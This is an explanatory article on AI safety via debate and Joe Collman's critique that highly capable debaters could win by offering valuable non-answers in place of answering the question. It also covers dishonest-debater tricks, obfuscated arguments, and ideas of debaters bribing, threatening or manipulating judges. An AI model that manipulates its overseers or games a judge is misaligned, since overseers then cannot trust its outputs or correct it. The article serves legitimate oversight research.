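# Joe Collman's critiques and extensions of AI safety via debate

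## What is AI safety via debate, and what part has Joe Collman played in it?

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems in which two systems argue for rival answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Joe Collman, who began studying the method in 2019, helped develop later versions of its rules and then argued that it guarantees less than many of its supporters think. His objections are mostly about what the original guarantees cover.

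### Grading work one does not understand

To train a system on what people want, a person usually has to demonstrate the task or judge the system's attempts. Some tasks are easy to demonstrate. A person can label images, for example, and the system learns to copy the labels. For other tasks, people can only judge the result. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but they can judge whether an attempt was good. Irving and colleagues were worried about a third group of tasks, where a person cannot judge the result either, because the answer is too complicated or its flaw too subtle.

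In *Writeup*, OpenAI's February 2020 progress report on debate, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and wrong answers. A similar problem had already occurred with an AI agent in a 3D simulator, which learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the 2D clip the human evaluator saw.

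Scalable oversight methods let people, or weaker models, supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. Debate is one of the older methods, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) still describes it as promising.

Debate does not address every way an AI system can go wrong. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human participants at OpenAI, told Filan (2021), the host of the AXRP podcast, that the goal is for overseers to know everything the model knows. Suppose a model recommends a plan because the plan would give the model power. A second copy of the model also knows this and earns a reward for pointing it out. But debate will not help with a robot that walks off a cliff because it doesn't know what cliffs are. Barnes also doubted that debate could extract knowledge that amounts to "this rule of thumb worked on all my training data", since checking this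 would mean going back through the data every time.

### How the game works

In the simplest version, both debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on the other.

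The judge can be a human or a model standing in for one. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. They expect this to work even if the model is weaker than the debaters, because they assume judging is easier than debating.

The running example in "AI safety via debate" is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and he would win if the debate ended there. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. This continues until one side no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of listing the merits of Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A debater who abandons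 that line ("Wait, no...Hawaii!") has in effect conceded, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

The full case for an answer is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies, far too big to show anyone. A debate stays short by following a single path through this tree. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path, provided that strong opponents chose it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can see who won the game, and the winner is probably the better player.

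The training is also modeled on Go. The system plays repeatedly against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did, and learns from its wins and losses. After training, it can state its answer without holding a debate. Barnes made a related point to Filan, that the transcript of any one debate proves little. A win is evidence for an answer only if the loser played reasonably and raised the criticisms that mattered. The verdicts provide a training signal, which should over time produce a model that gives correct answers.

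Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent under attack, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Barnes told Filan that she used to share the doubts that watching political debates can raise. She came to see political debate as weak evidence, because hardly anyone has tried to design debating rules that favour the truth. AI also allows rules that are impossible with people, such as questioning a saved copy of a debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. She still thought it was a real problem that a capable system might find arguments that wrongly convince people. Debate appealed to her partly because she thought it might be close to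 the best anyone can expect. She said "we're kind of screwed overall" if people can't lean even slightly towards the truth when two equally matched debaters argue in front of them.

### What the theorem says

The theoretical case for debate borrows from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

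Working alone, the judge H can answer questions in the class P, which are those a polynomial-time program can solve. If a single AI system is allowed to give H a proposed solution x to check, H can answer questions in at most the class NP, where a solution may be very hard to find but is easy to check, as with a large sudoku.

Now add an opponent. Alice chooses a statement x to make the judge say yes, and Bob, having seen it, chooses a statement y to make the judge say no. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

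∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1,

which reads: for the question q there is some x such that, whatever y Bob picks, the judge still says yes. The formula covers every possible reply, yet the judge looks at only one. Bob does the searching. If he plays perfectly he will produce the most damaging reply there is, and if that one fails, so would all the others.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and lets the judge settle harder questions. Suppose the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question. The theorem is that for any problem in the class PSPACE, one can then choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in which each debater does as well as possible against the other, solves the problem. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long.

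Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a version with small numbers, the question is how many primes there are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. The rules make her split her claim between the two halves of the range, so she says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first figure is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. She then says there is one in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to name the prime. She picks 15, the judge notices that it is 3 times 5, and Bob wins.

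The judge only checked that Alice's figures added up at each split and then tested one number. However Alice divides a false total, at least one part must be false, so Bob always has something to challenge. If she had given the true total, six, and split it truthfully, he would have had nothing to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a dispute about 2^100 numbers, far more than anyone could count, comes down to a single number after a hundred splits. OpenAI describes a similar hope for ordinary questions, that the debaters will narrow their disagreement to simpler and simpler factual disputes until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

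This result relies heavily on two assumptions. One is that Bob always knows which half to challenge. This is easy with sixteen numbers, but with 2^100 he needs either enormous computing power or a very good shortcut. In *Debate update*, written in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano say that the result needs computationally unbounded debaters. They never expected to have such debaters, but had hoped that real ones would understand a subject well enough to find the weak spot without going through everything. They came to think this was too optimistic, because in their experiments a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate.

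The other assumption concerns the judge. The theorem allows the judge to be chosen to suit the problem, and the one used is a program that only checks whether the last step is correct. The one experiment in the 2018 paper also used a program as the judge. Two agents argued over an image of a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a classifier, and with six pixels the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. A human judge, however, is given instructions and may come across reasons to disregard them. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Collman (2021) starts from this difference and argues that highly capable debaters will win by offering valuable information that does not answer the question.

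Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that the judge's weakness need not, in principle, limit what debate can teach a system. That is encouraging, but the theorem assumes perfect play and a perfectly obedient judge.

### Equilibrium and training

Discussions of debate often shift between two questions. The first is what happens at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only their own strategy. (Irving and colleagues prefer this term to "optimal play" for their general claims, partly because both debaters move at once in some versions of the game.) The second is what happens during training, which may not reach equilibrium and which produces a working system at every stage.

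The 2018 paper treats the two separately. Its authors hope that at every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They hope separately that self-play will come close to an equilibrium and stay there, but describe how it might not. The debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments because they no longer meet any, and then start losing to the first dishonest strategy that reappears. They also hope that debaters at equilibrium will be about as capable as AI trained without safety measures. This matters for adoption, since a safe method that produces much weaker systems would struggle to compete with unsafe ones.

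The theorem applies only to the first of these hopes, and only under its two assumptions. A proof that honesty wins at equilibrium would not show that a half-trained system is honest. A strange result at equilibrium also may not matter in practice, if developers get all the useful work they need long before training reaches it. Collman distinguishes two kinds of optimal play, the best policy given perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power, and the best policy for a model with fixed knowledge, size and computing power. He thinks his argument is clearer in the first case, but he describes the problem as primarily one for training.

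### Collman's part in the work

The earliest public record of Collman's work on debate is a $10,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports small projects on risks to humanity's future. Habryka (2019), writing for the fund that November, describes a solo project in which Collman, guided by the AI researcher David Krueger, would learn the field and explore questions about debate. The fund relied more on Krueger's judgement and on references than on any results.

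Barnes and colleagues thanked Collman, among others, for helpful conversations in their progress report of 5 February 2020. He then began to collaborate with Barnes directly. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report records another $25,000 grant to him, partly to help her test debate with human participants and partly to build simplified environments where machine learning systems could debate. In their update of 23 December 2020, Barnes and Christiano credit him with helping to develop the structured debate mechanisms, in which debaters state separate claims and the next round addresses one that they dispute. He was not one of the project's two lead researchers.

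His post on optimal play came out five weeks later, on 27 January 2021, according to LessWrong's *Debate (AI safety technique)* topic page. He thanks Barnes, Christiano and Krueger for giving him a much better grasp of debate, and says they aren't responsible for any confusion in the argument. Collman had just spent a year helping to repair the rules of debate, and his criticism applies to both the original and the repaired rules.

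Since then his contributions have mostly been comments on other people's work. In 2024 he responded on LessWrong to researchers who had posted new debate experiments with language models. In *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, he also presses the safety researcher Rohin Shah on whether research of this kind makes anyone safer. But he has not rejected debate. When Knight Lee proposed in April 2025 that developers reward models for investigating their own dishonesty, Collman replied that the hoped-for advantages were "the kind of thing AI safety via debate already aims at", pointed Lee to the pages on debate in a recent Google DeepMind paper, and asked what the key differences were.

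## If both debaters play perfectly, will the judge reward an answer to the question?

The PSPACE theorem needs a judge who follows instructions, so the instructions matter. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Abram Demski considered several rules for picking a winner and found a fault in each. Collman also started by asking what to tell the judge, but he explains in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* that he came to think the judge's actual behavior mattered more. With extremely capable debaters, he says, the judge will behave "however the debaters are able to persuade the judge to act".

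### How a non-answer can win

A consequentialist judge chooses a verdict for its consequences rather than to follow the instructions. Collman thinks that, whatever the official question, such a judge decides which verdict would be best for the world according to their own values. Usually this makes no difference, because a judge who wants a good question-answering system has reason to reward good answers. It matters when a debater offers something the judge values more than following the instructions.

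Collman thinks debaters who play perfectly can always make such an offer, because they know things that would be enormously valuable to hear soon. Those things will rarely have much to do with the question. Suppose an answer can be at most k bits long, which allows 2^k possible messages. The judge is then really deciding which message it would be best to select, and the best one is usually the same whether the official question was about arithmetic or tax law. The official question matters only where it saves space, such as by letting Bob write "4" instead of "2 + 2 = 4".

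Collman's example is the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers 4. Bob instead describes something people could do immediately to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), solve many coordination problems and move towards aligned AI. He also argues convincingly that, by the judge's own values, rewarding this output is best for the world.

The judge has a reason to vote for Bob because the verdict trains the system. A win for Bob makes the system more likely to volunteer such plans in future, rather than say 4. The plan's usefulness is not in itself a reason, since the judge has already read the plan and can act on it even if Alice wins.

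Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to reward the most useful true statement. Under that instruction, Bob might not even need to talk the judge out of following the rules. Collman assumes a stricter instruction, to select the response that best answers the question, and thinks Bob would still win.

### When the value outweighs the rules

Collman gives no formula, but one can write his condition as an inequality (the notation and numbers here are not his). The non-answer N beats the direct answer A when

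V(N) − V(A) > C,

where V is the value the judge sees in rewarding each output and C is the harm the judge expects from breaking the rules. Say that rewarding "4" is worth 1 and breaking the rules costs 100. If a half-trained Bob can only offer something worth 20, the difference is 19 and Alice wins. A better-trained Bob offers something worth 5,000 and wins easily. A stricter judge, who puts the cost at 10,000, would still choose Alice, but only until Bob finds something worth more than 10,001.

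Collman suspects that real systems could reach this point quite soon after they become useful for answering general questions. Once a system is better than its users at working out what they should ask next, it will often know something more useful than a direct answer. The point is reached when the difference in value exceeds C. He expects the change to be gradual, with debaters first clarifying or generalising the question, then adding extra material, and eventually ignoring the question.

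The appending stage exposes a weakness in the 2 + 2 example. Bob could say "4, and by the way" and then give nearly all of his plan. If the shorter plan is worth 4,990, the judge gets more than 5,000 minus 100 without breaking any rule. Collman replies that, under a length limit, any bits used for the answer could have been used for something better. He guesses that optimal debaters would use no bits on direct answers to most questions. But for a one-digit answer, this holds only if the last few bits of the plan are worth more than C. His claim is easier to believe for questions whose proper answer would take up most of the available space.

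Collman is more than 99% confident that the problem exists for optimal play with consequentialist human judges. He is only 70% confident that he hasn't overlooked a trivial fix and that developers can't safely ignore the problem. His higher confidence in the first claim comes largely from the definitions. A judge who cares only about consequences, and who hears the best possible case about them, will act on that case. Collman expects some readers to find the core of his argument almost trivially obvious.

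It is harder to say how many real judges would behave like this and how capable the debaters would have to be, and Collman acknowledges that he relies on intuition here. Referees and examiners mostly stick to their rules, but they are not offered a way to save the world in return for a favourable decision, as a debate judge might be.

### What it costs to lose the question

Collman doesn't claim that a system trained this way would be misaligned. If unlimited training produced a system that always gave the most useful information in the world, he would be happy to have that problem, but he is concerned about the period before then.

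During training, developers steer a question-answering system by choosing the questions. If the debaters ignore the questions, asking a new one no longer produces new training data. To get new data, the developers would have to change the world so that different information became the most valuable, which is much harder. Each debate changes the world slightly because people now have its output, so the debaters would not keep repeating themselves, though they might still repeat an instruction that nobody had followed yet.

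If the output can be about anything, developers also lose any protection they might have gained by keeping to a narrow class of questions on which honest answers reliably win or dishonest answers would do little harm. Debaters can look for whatever best exploits the judge's biases, and Collman thinks most judges would be biased towards a radical plan to save the world over a reminder to follow the rules.

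At every later step, a debater faces the same choice between supporting an earlier claim and saying something new and valuable. Collman expects transcripts full of important claims, each supported only until a new claim becomes a better use of space. That could be fine for ideas that people can test cheaply and safely, but perhaps neither debater would gain anything by checking that an idea that looks safe to test really is.

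### Objections and replies

One objection is that the judge can reward "4" today, and someone can ask about existential risk tomorrow, through a more careful process. Collman replies that even a short delay loses a great deal. By his rough estimate, the expansion of the universe carries about two stars out of humanity's reach every second, with an expected loss of at least 10^20 possible lives. He thinks each second of delay in reducing existential risk does far more damage, perhaps equivalent to losing ten million stars.

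Only a judge who cares a great deal about people who might live in the distant future will find these figures persuasive. Collman's better reply is that anyone who relies on debate to answer questions has to be confident that no persuasive argument for a non-answer exists, so doubting his particular argument is not enough. Caution doesn't clearly favour Alice either. Bob could propose a way to make the debate rules safer, and a cautious judge would have trouble explaining why rewarding "4" was better.

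Another objection to Bob's non-answer is that if rewarding non-answers seriously damages training, a judge who cares about consequences should refuse to do it. Collman finds this plausible, but thinks it would succeed only when the non-answer isn't much more valuable than the answer. Bob could also reply that training needs direct answers only to important questions, and that this one isn't important. Collman thinks the objection better supports a stochastic judge, who picks the direct answer with a probability p that depends on the context, and otherwise picks the non-answer.

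However, that would not make the debaters mix their behaviour in the same proportions. If they know p, they will always do better with a direct answer when it is above one half and with a non-answer when it is below. Randomising therefore helps only if the judge already leans towards the rules.

Two commenters doubted that the judge had any reason to vote for Bob, since the judge can use both answers whoever wins. One said they would probably pick "4" while being very interested in the plan. Collman agrees that the judge can use both, but offers an analogy. The people running a debate are in a burning building that is also about to fall off a cliff, and they have asked what time to have lunch. Alice convinces the judge that there is a fire, and Bob suggests one o'clock. The judge doesn't need an elaborate theory to want more warnings like Alice's, and may simply think, "Why are you still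 talking to me about lunch??" Collman believes that hardly anyone would vote for Bob here, and that we wouldn't want the values of someone who did to have much influence.

The analogy makes it easy to believe that ordinary people would break the rules in an emergency, but its emergency is a fire, which anyone can check for by looking. A judge would have to take much of a plan for reducing existential risk on trust, and would also have to believe that the verdict still affects training. Collman expects that if the training signal were the only good argument for ignoring questions, debaters who knew that training had ended would go back to answering them.

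A commenter also argued that if rewarding the non-answer really is best, there is no problem. If it isn't, a rational judge would realise this and refuse, so the non-answer could win only if the debater manipulated the judge. Collman replied that he had not assumed rational judges, and that all humans have inconsistencies that optimal play would exploit. He agreed that ignoring the question is a problem only where manipulation is possible, but argued that legitimate exceptions would hide illegitimate ones. A non-answer would be a warning sign if well-behaved systems always answered the question, but it is much weaker evidence that something has gone wrong if they sometimes ignore the question for good reasons.

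He says further oversight would not restore the warning sign, because the winning exceptions would then be those that persuade both the judge and the overseers. Judges also can't rule out exceptions in advance, since people can't bind themselves just by saying so. This reply needs only a few justified exceptions, not lost stars or debaters who ignore most questions. The conclusion it supports, that it will be harder to notice when debate has failed, is more modest than the post's title.

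Others expect worse from optimal play than an unanswered question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raises the possibility that debaters could bribe or threaten the judge, which would work as long as the judge believed they could follow through. One commenter on Collman's post thought that perfect debaters would damage the judge's mind rather than offer useful plans. Collman accepts that debate could fail in many ways, but he claims that even when it works, a judge who comes to believe only true things can still decide that the better answer shouldn't win.

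### Changing the judge or the permitted answers

One of several repairs Collman considers is to discard the output of every debate that a human judges and use only the verdict, for training. Users would see outputs only from debates judged by a model that predicts what a human would say. The human judge could then no longer favour Bob's plan because of what people would do with it. But Bob still wins, because the main reason to vote for him was the verdict's effect on training, which this repair leaves in place.

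Developers could also look for a judge who follows rules on principle, whom Collman calls "Kant 2.0". Even this judge might be open to persuasion, and a strict rule-follower might reward a correct answer that was dangerous to publish. A second judge who considered consequences could screen the answers for danger. Still, Collman doubts that any human would follow the debate rules in all circumstances. A stricter judge has a higher C in the inequality, which he thinks can make a big difference to when the problem appears but can't remove it.

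He is also sceptical about adding a third system to argue for following the rules. Someone would have to train it, probably with human verdicts. And if a persuasive argument for the rules existed, an optimal debater would already have given a direct answer and used that argument to defend it. With imperfect debaters, the third system might still succeed, perhaps in 30% of cases.

Limiting the permitted answers helps more. If debaters can only answer yes or no, or choose from a list, Bob can't submit his plan as an answer, and Collman thinks this solves the problem in practice. But it also makes the system much less useful. Many questions have no known list of answers, and narrowing one down through a long series of yes-or-no questions is slow. Sometimes the only safe response is to point out that the question rests on a mistake. In the discussion he started, abramdemski relays a similar criticism,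 that the answer to an apparently binary question is often something like "it depends". The limit also doesn't apply to the speeches, so a debater defending the wrong answer could still fill theirs with valuable information and ask for the win in return. If the judge agreed, they would be rewarding a false answer instead of an irrelevant one.

Collman concluded that reliable answers from highly capable debaters seem to require a non-human judge for every debate. A model that only predicts human verdicts would not be enough, since it would learn to predict the exceptions too. The judge would have to use debate to serve human values within certain limits, without reapplying those values in each verdict, and Collman did not know how to build such a judge.

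Researchers have since trained debaters with language models as judges, and these judges have weaknesses too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one debater solve mathematics problems and another criticise the solutions, and told the judge to rule only on whether the final answer was correct. In early runs without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. In a separate test without a critic, the judge compared two solutions and was swayed by things other than correctness. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that three judge models became slightly more lenient on average when the prompt mentioned the consequences of their verdicts, though apparently not because they had reasoned about those consequences. So a model judge might ignore Bob's appeal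 to the good of the world and still depart from its instructions for a worse reason, such as the length of a critique.

In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to judge the training of the next generation, while people design the rules, audit the results and improve the protocol. Human judgement would then enter at the audits. An auditor who found a brilliant non-answer would face the same temptation as Collman's judge, but would have more time to think and wouldn't have to pick a winner immediately.

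Collman is more hopeful about formats in which people judge each step separately, as in structured debate. The judge might see only one disputed claim and about a thousand characters from each debater. Bob can still assert that the judge should break the rules, but the judge probably won't see his full justification. Collman thinks most judges would then follow their instructions, but he is wary of claiming that a superintelligent system couldn't persuade a carefully chosen and trained judge in a thousand characters. He expects the problem to arise eventually for almost every format and almost every human judge, though at very different levels of debater capability.

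### Tests and follow-ups

Collman asked readers how to test the argument without assuming its conclusion. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, and the usual experimental designs can't provide one. The prompts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assign each debater one of two opposing statements and forbid them to abandon it. Kenton and colleagues penalized the solver for failing to give a final answer in the required format. A direct test would need free-form answers, debaters with something valuable to offer, and human judges who believed that their verdicts would shape a system they cared about.

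The 2021 post also promised posts on two related ideas, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) and HCH, but neither post seems to have appeared. In IDA, a person works with AI assistants, developers train a new system to imitate the combination, and the process repeats. HCH is an idealised version in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Collman thought human motives could cause trouble in both, but less clearly than in debate, because developers might be amplifying an obedient assistant instead of a person.

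In a later comment, Collman wrote that he thought the crux was more likely to be whether debate can help to automate alignment research safely than whether it can work for arbitrarily powerful systems. For automating alignment research, it matters how far short of optimal play debaters would start to ignore questions. His 2021 post offers only the intuition that this might happen soon after debaters become useful.

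## Which changes to the rules did Collman help develop, and what do they guarantee?

Collman helped repair rules that came out of experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics in front of human judges. Whenever the dishonest side found a way to win, Barnes, Christiano and their team changed the rules. This stopped several tricks, but the team eventually met one it could not stop.

### Arguing about icebergs

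The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take little mathematics but that most people get wrong. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts. The debaters understood the physics, but the judges didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a worse one by any means available.

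The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They thought honest debaters needed a systematic advantage, not just a small statistical edge. Suitable judges were hard to find. Many workers recruited online paid little attention, so the team began to accept only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

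Barnes and Christiano give no final success rate to compare with the 90% target. They list ways to cheat, each with the rule that addresses it. The list comes from a small group of people who were trying hard to break their own game, so it is good evidence that the tricks exist but weaker evidence that the rules would stop a more inventive cheat.

### Making a debater commit

The early debates were free exchanges of short messages. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject.

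Structured debate stops debaters from steering the debate away from a weak claim, though they can still dodge questions about it. Each debater states separate claims and objects to the other's. One disputed claim then becomes the whole subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Barnes and Christiano do not say which of the structured mechanisms were Collman's ideas. The basic format of successive rounds and cross-examination were both already in place in February 2020, before he began working with Barnes directly, and the team traced cross-examination to a conversation with Chelsea Voss. Collman therefore probably contributed to the refinements made later that year, though the acknowledgement is too brief to confirm this.

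Dividing an argument into pieces gave dishonest debaters a new way to mislead, by making claims that were each true but together suggested something false. An honest opponent who had to attack one claim would find nothing wrong with any of them. Each round now also includes the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can dispute that question and explain why the pieces don't support the conclusion.

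Judges also began comparing two answers to a question, which is easier than deciding whether a claim is true. A debate can get stuck on a claim like "The King of France is bald," which is neither clearly true nor clearly false because France has no king.

A consequentialist judge may interpret "better" differently from how the team intended. The team meant a better answer to the question, but the judge may choose the answer that would have better consequences if rewarded. Asking about truth leaves less room for that reading, although a determined judge could ignore either instruction.

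### Questioning a copy

Shifting meanings were harder to deal with. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He says three lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If his opponent challenges the first figure, he lists 2, 3 and 5, and if she challenges the second, he lists 5 and 7. He has counted 5 twice, but each figure is defensible by itself.

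In this case the opponent could ask what "between" means. Ambiguity was a worse problem in the physics debates, where "the displacement due to the iceberg" might or might not include the air bubble, and might refer to the volume under water or to the effect of the weight. A debater can't rule out every reading in 250 characters, and the judge can't just punish ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too.

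Cross-examination deals with this by letting the opponent question a copy saved when the debater made the statement. The copy has no information about which claim the opponent later challenged, so it can't choose the meaning that protects that claim. If it says that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the two ranges overlap and the sum is wrong. If it says that 5 is excluded, only 7 is left and the second figure is wrong. If different copies answer differently, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

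Human debaters can't be copied, so the team needed substitutes for copies. One let a debater who got an unexpected reply return to where the term first appeared and choose again, which depended on both sides acting in good faith. Another brought in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement and had to reply from the debater's notes. This gave debaters a reason to write down what they meant.

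These changes would not stop Bob, the debater in Collman's example who is asked for the sum of 2 and 2 and offers a plan to save the world instead. Cross-examination exposes debaters who give inconsistent answers, but Bob can tell every questioner that he is ignoring the question and give the same excellent reason each time.

### Paying to continue, and scoring confidence

If the debater who picks the next claim is chosen at random, a dishonest debater can raise the same question whenever they are picked, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can settle. To address this, the team had each debater say at the end of a round whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one will, that debater chooses the next claim. If both will, one of them is picked at random to choose. If neither will, the debate ends.

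An honest debater with a sound argument has reason to pay the fee, because she expects to reach a claim that wins. A debater arguing in circles keeps paying without ever reaching such a claim. If he refuses to pay, the judge has two rival answers and no reason to trust his. The fee is less likely to deter a debater who expects a large reward at the end, as Bob would if the judge were likely to accept his offer.

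Uncertain claims needed a different kind of scoring. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater correctly says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The more confident answer looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time under win-or-lose judging. Training debaters to win would therefore teach them to exaggerate their confidence.

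Barnes and Christiano instead train debaters to maximise their expected score under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best average score when they state their real beliefs. Under a logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the debater gave to what happened. When the claim is true, the exaggerator beats the honest debater by ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.020. When it is false, he loses to her by ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.298. His average result is

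0.98 × 0.020 − 0.02 × 5.298 ≈ −0.086,

a loss of about 0.086 nats per claim (the nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). He still wins most of the time, but his rare defeats cost more than all his victories bring in.

A related rule deals with claims that depend on each other. Suppose a false argument needs both A and B, and the honest debater knows that they can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If she gives each a 50% chance, a judge who multiplies the two will think the argument has a 25% chance of being right. Under the rule, debaters instead give the chance of B assuming that A is true. The honest debater can then answer zero, which makes the product zero too.

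In a debate, however, a claim counts as true when the judge accepts it. A scoring rule rewards debaters for accurately predicting the judge's verdict, whatever that verdict depends on. If the judge decides based on consequences, the best prediction will take that into account.

### Errors that nobody can find

The trick that still worked under all these rules first appeared when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong, but when she argued the honest side, she couldn't say where the mistake was.

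Barnes and Christiano illustrate such obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater says the number is not prime. She runs a standard test and proves that the test works, without finding the factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime. In a slightly tidied version of their example, he splits his case into two claims, that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none between X and its square root.

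One of his claims must be false, because every number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. But he has chosen X so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side, so his opponent doesn't know which claim to attack. If she could always tell which one was false, she could keep halving the range until she found the factor, and RSA encryption depends on finding it being extremely hard. She can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and he can say the same about her proof.

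They don't think this case would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a proof about a test is much easier than finding factors, and that failing to find a mistake is therefore stronger evidence for her side than for the dishonest debater's. They worry that the same method works where nobody can see such a difference in difficulty. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably hold if his answer were right and has about a 50% chance of holding if it is wrong. Then he supports that claim in the same way, and so on. In a version they work out in formal logic, each step doubles the number of claims, and exactly one is always false. After ten steps there are 1,024 claims, and an opponent who guesses at every branch has less than one chance in a thousand of reaching the false one.

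As far as they could tell, someone could build an argument like this for every physics question they studied. The honest arguments looked uncomfortably similar to these. Two honest argument trees had about 30 claims each when less than half of either was complete, and a mistake in any of many claims could invalidate the conclusion. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the smallest claims, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

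### What is left of the theorem

For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination had extended the original result from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be far too long to read, but the judge doesn't have to, because the honest debater can expose any inconsistency by questioning copies of her opponent about the lines that matter.

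Debaters limited to polynomial time lose nearly all of this. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people could then trust only answers to problems in MA, the class where a yes answer has a short proof that a fast program can check using random numbers. MA is essentially NP with randomness added, and in the 2018 analysis a single system with no opponent could already reach NP. The equilibrium guarantee was that a lie loses to the best possible reply, so a lie may win if neither debater can find that reply.

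The practical loss is smaller than these classes suggest. People could still trust an argument that was short compared with the computation spent on training, even if it was much longer than an unaided person could follow. They could also trust an argument that held up despite a few mistakes. But experts are often right to be 90% confident in something when they can't write out a case that a layperson could check step by step. Much of what they know comes from having seen many examples. For this kind of knowledge, Barnes was looking to imitative generalization, which she discussed with Filan as an addition to debate. It involves searching for notes that would let people make a model's predictions themselves.

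Obfuscated arguments and Collman's question-ignoring argument raise problems for debate at different levels of computing power. With unlimited computing power, the honest debater finds every flaw, so obfuscation stops working, but Collman thinks his own argument is clearest in this case. With modest computing power, the debaters may have nothing to offer that would tempt a judge away from the question, but obfuscation may already be a problem. Developers would need a range of capability that avoids both problems, and the 2020 work doesn't show that one exists.

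### Betting on the flaw instead of finding it

In June 2025, a group that included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute published prover-estimator debate, which drops the requirement that someone locate the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one claim for the next round, and a person judges the claims in the last round.

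If Alice lies by obfuscation, Bob only has to give probabilities that she can't improve on. In the RSA case, he could say that the factor is equally likely to be in either part of the range. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she can't profit by betting against him. The group proved that Bob can find suitable probabilities with computing power comparable to hers, and that her expected reward for lying is then close to zero. This guarantee depends on Bob knowing roughly what Alice knows, as he would if both were copies of one model, so it would fail if Alice were much more capable.

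An honest Alice also has to be able to win. If Bob gives false probabilities at the top, he must either keep doing so all the way down, where the human judge contradicts him, or start telling the truth. Alice is rewarded when that happens, and the rewards grow so fast from round to round that this reward outweighs everything before it. With rewards of 1, 3, 9 and 27, for instance, the last is larger than the other three together.

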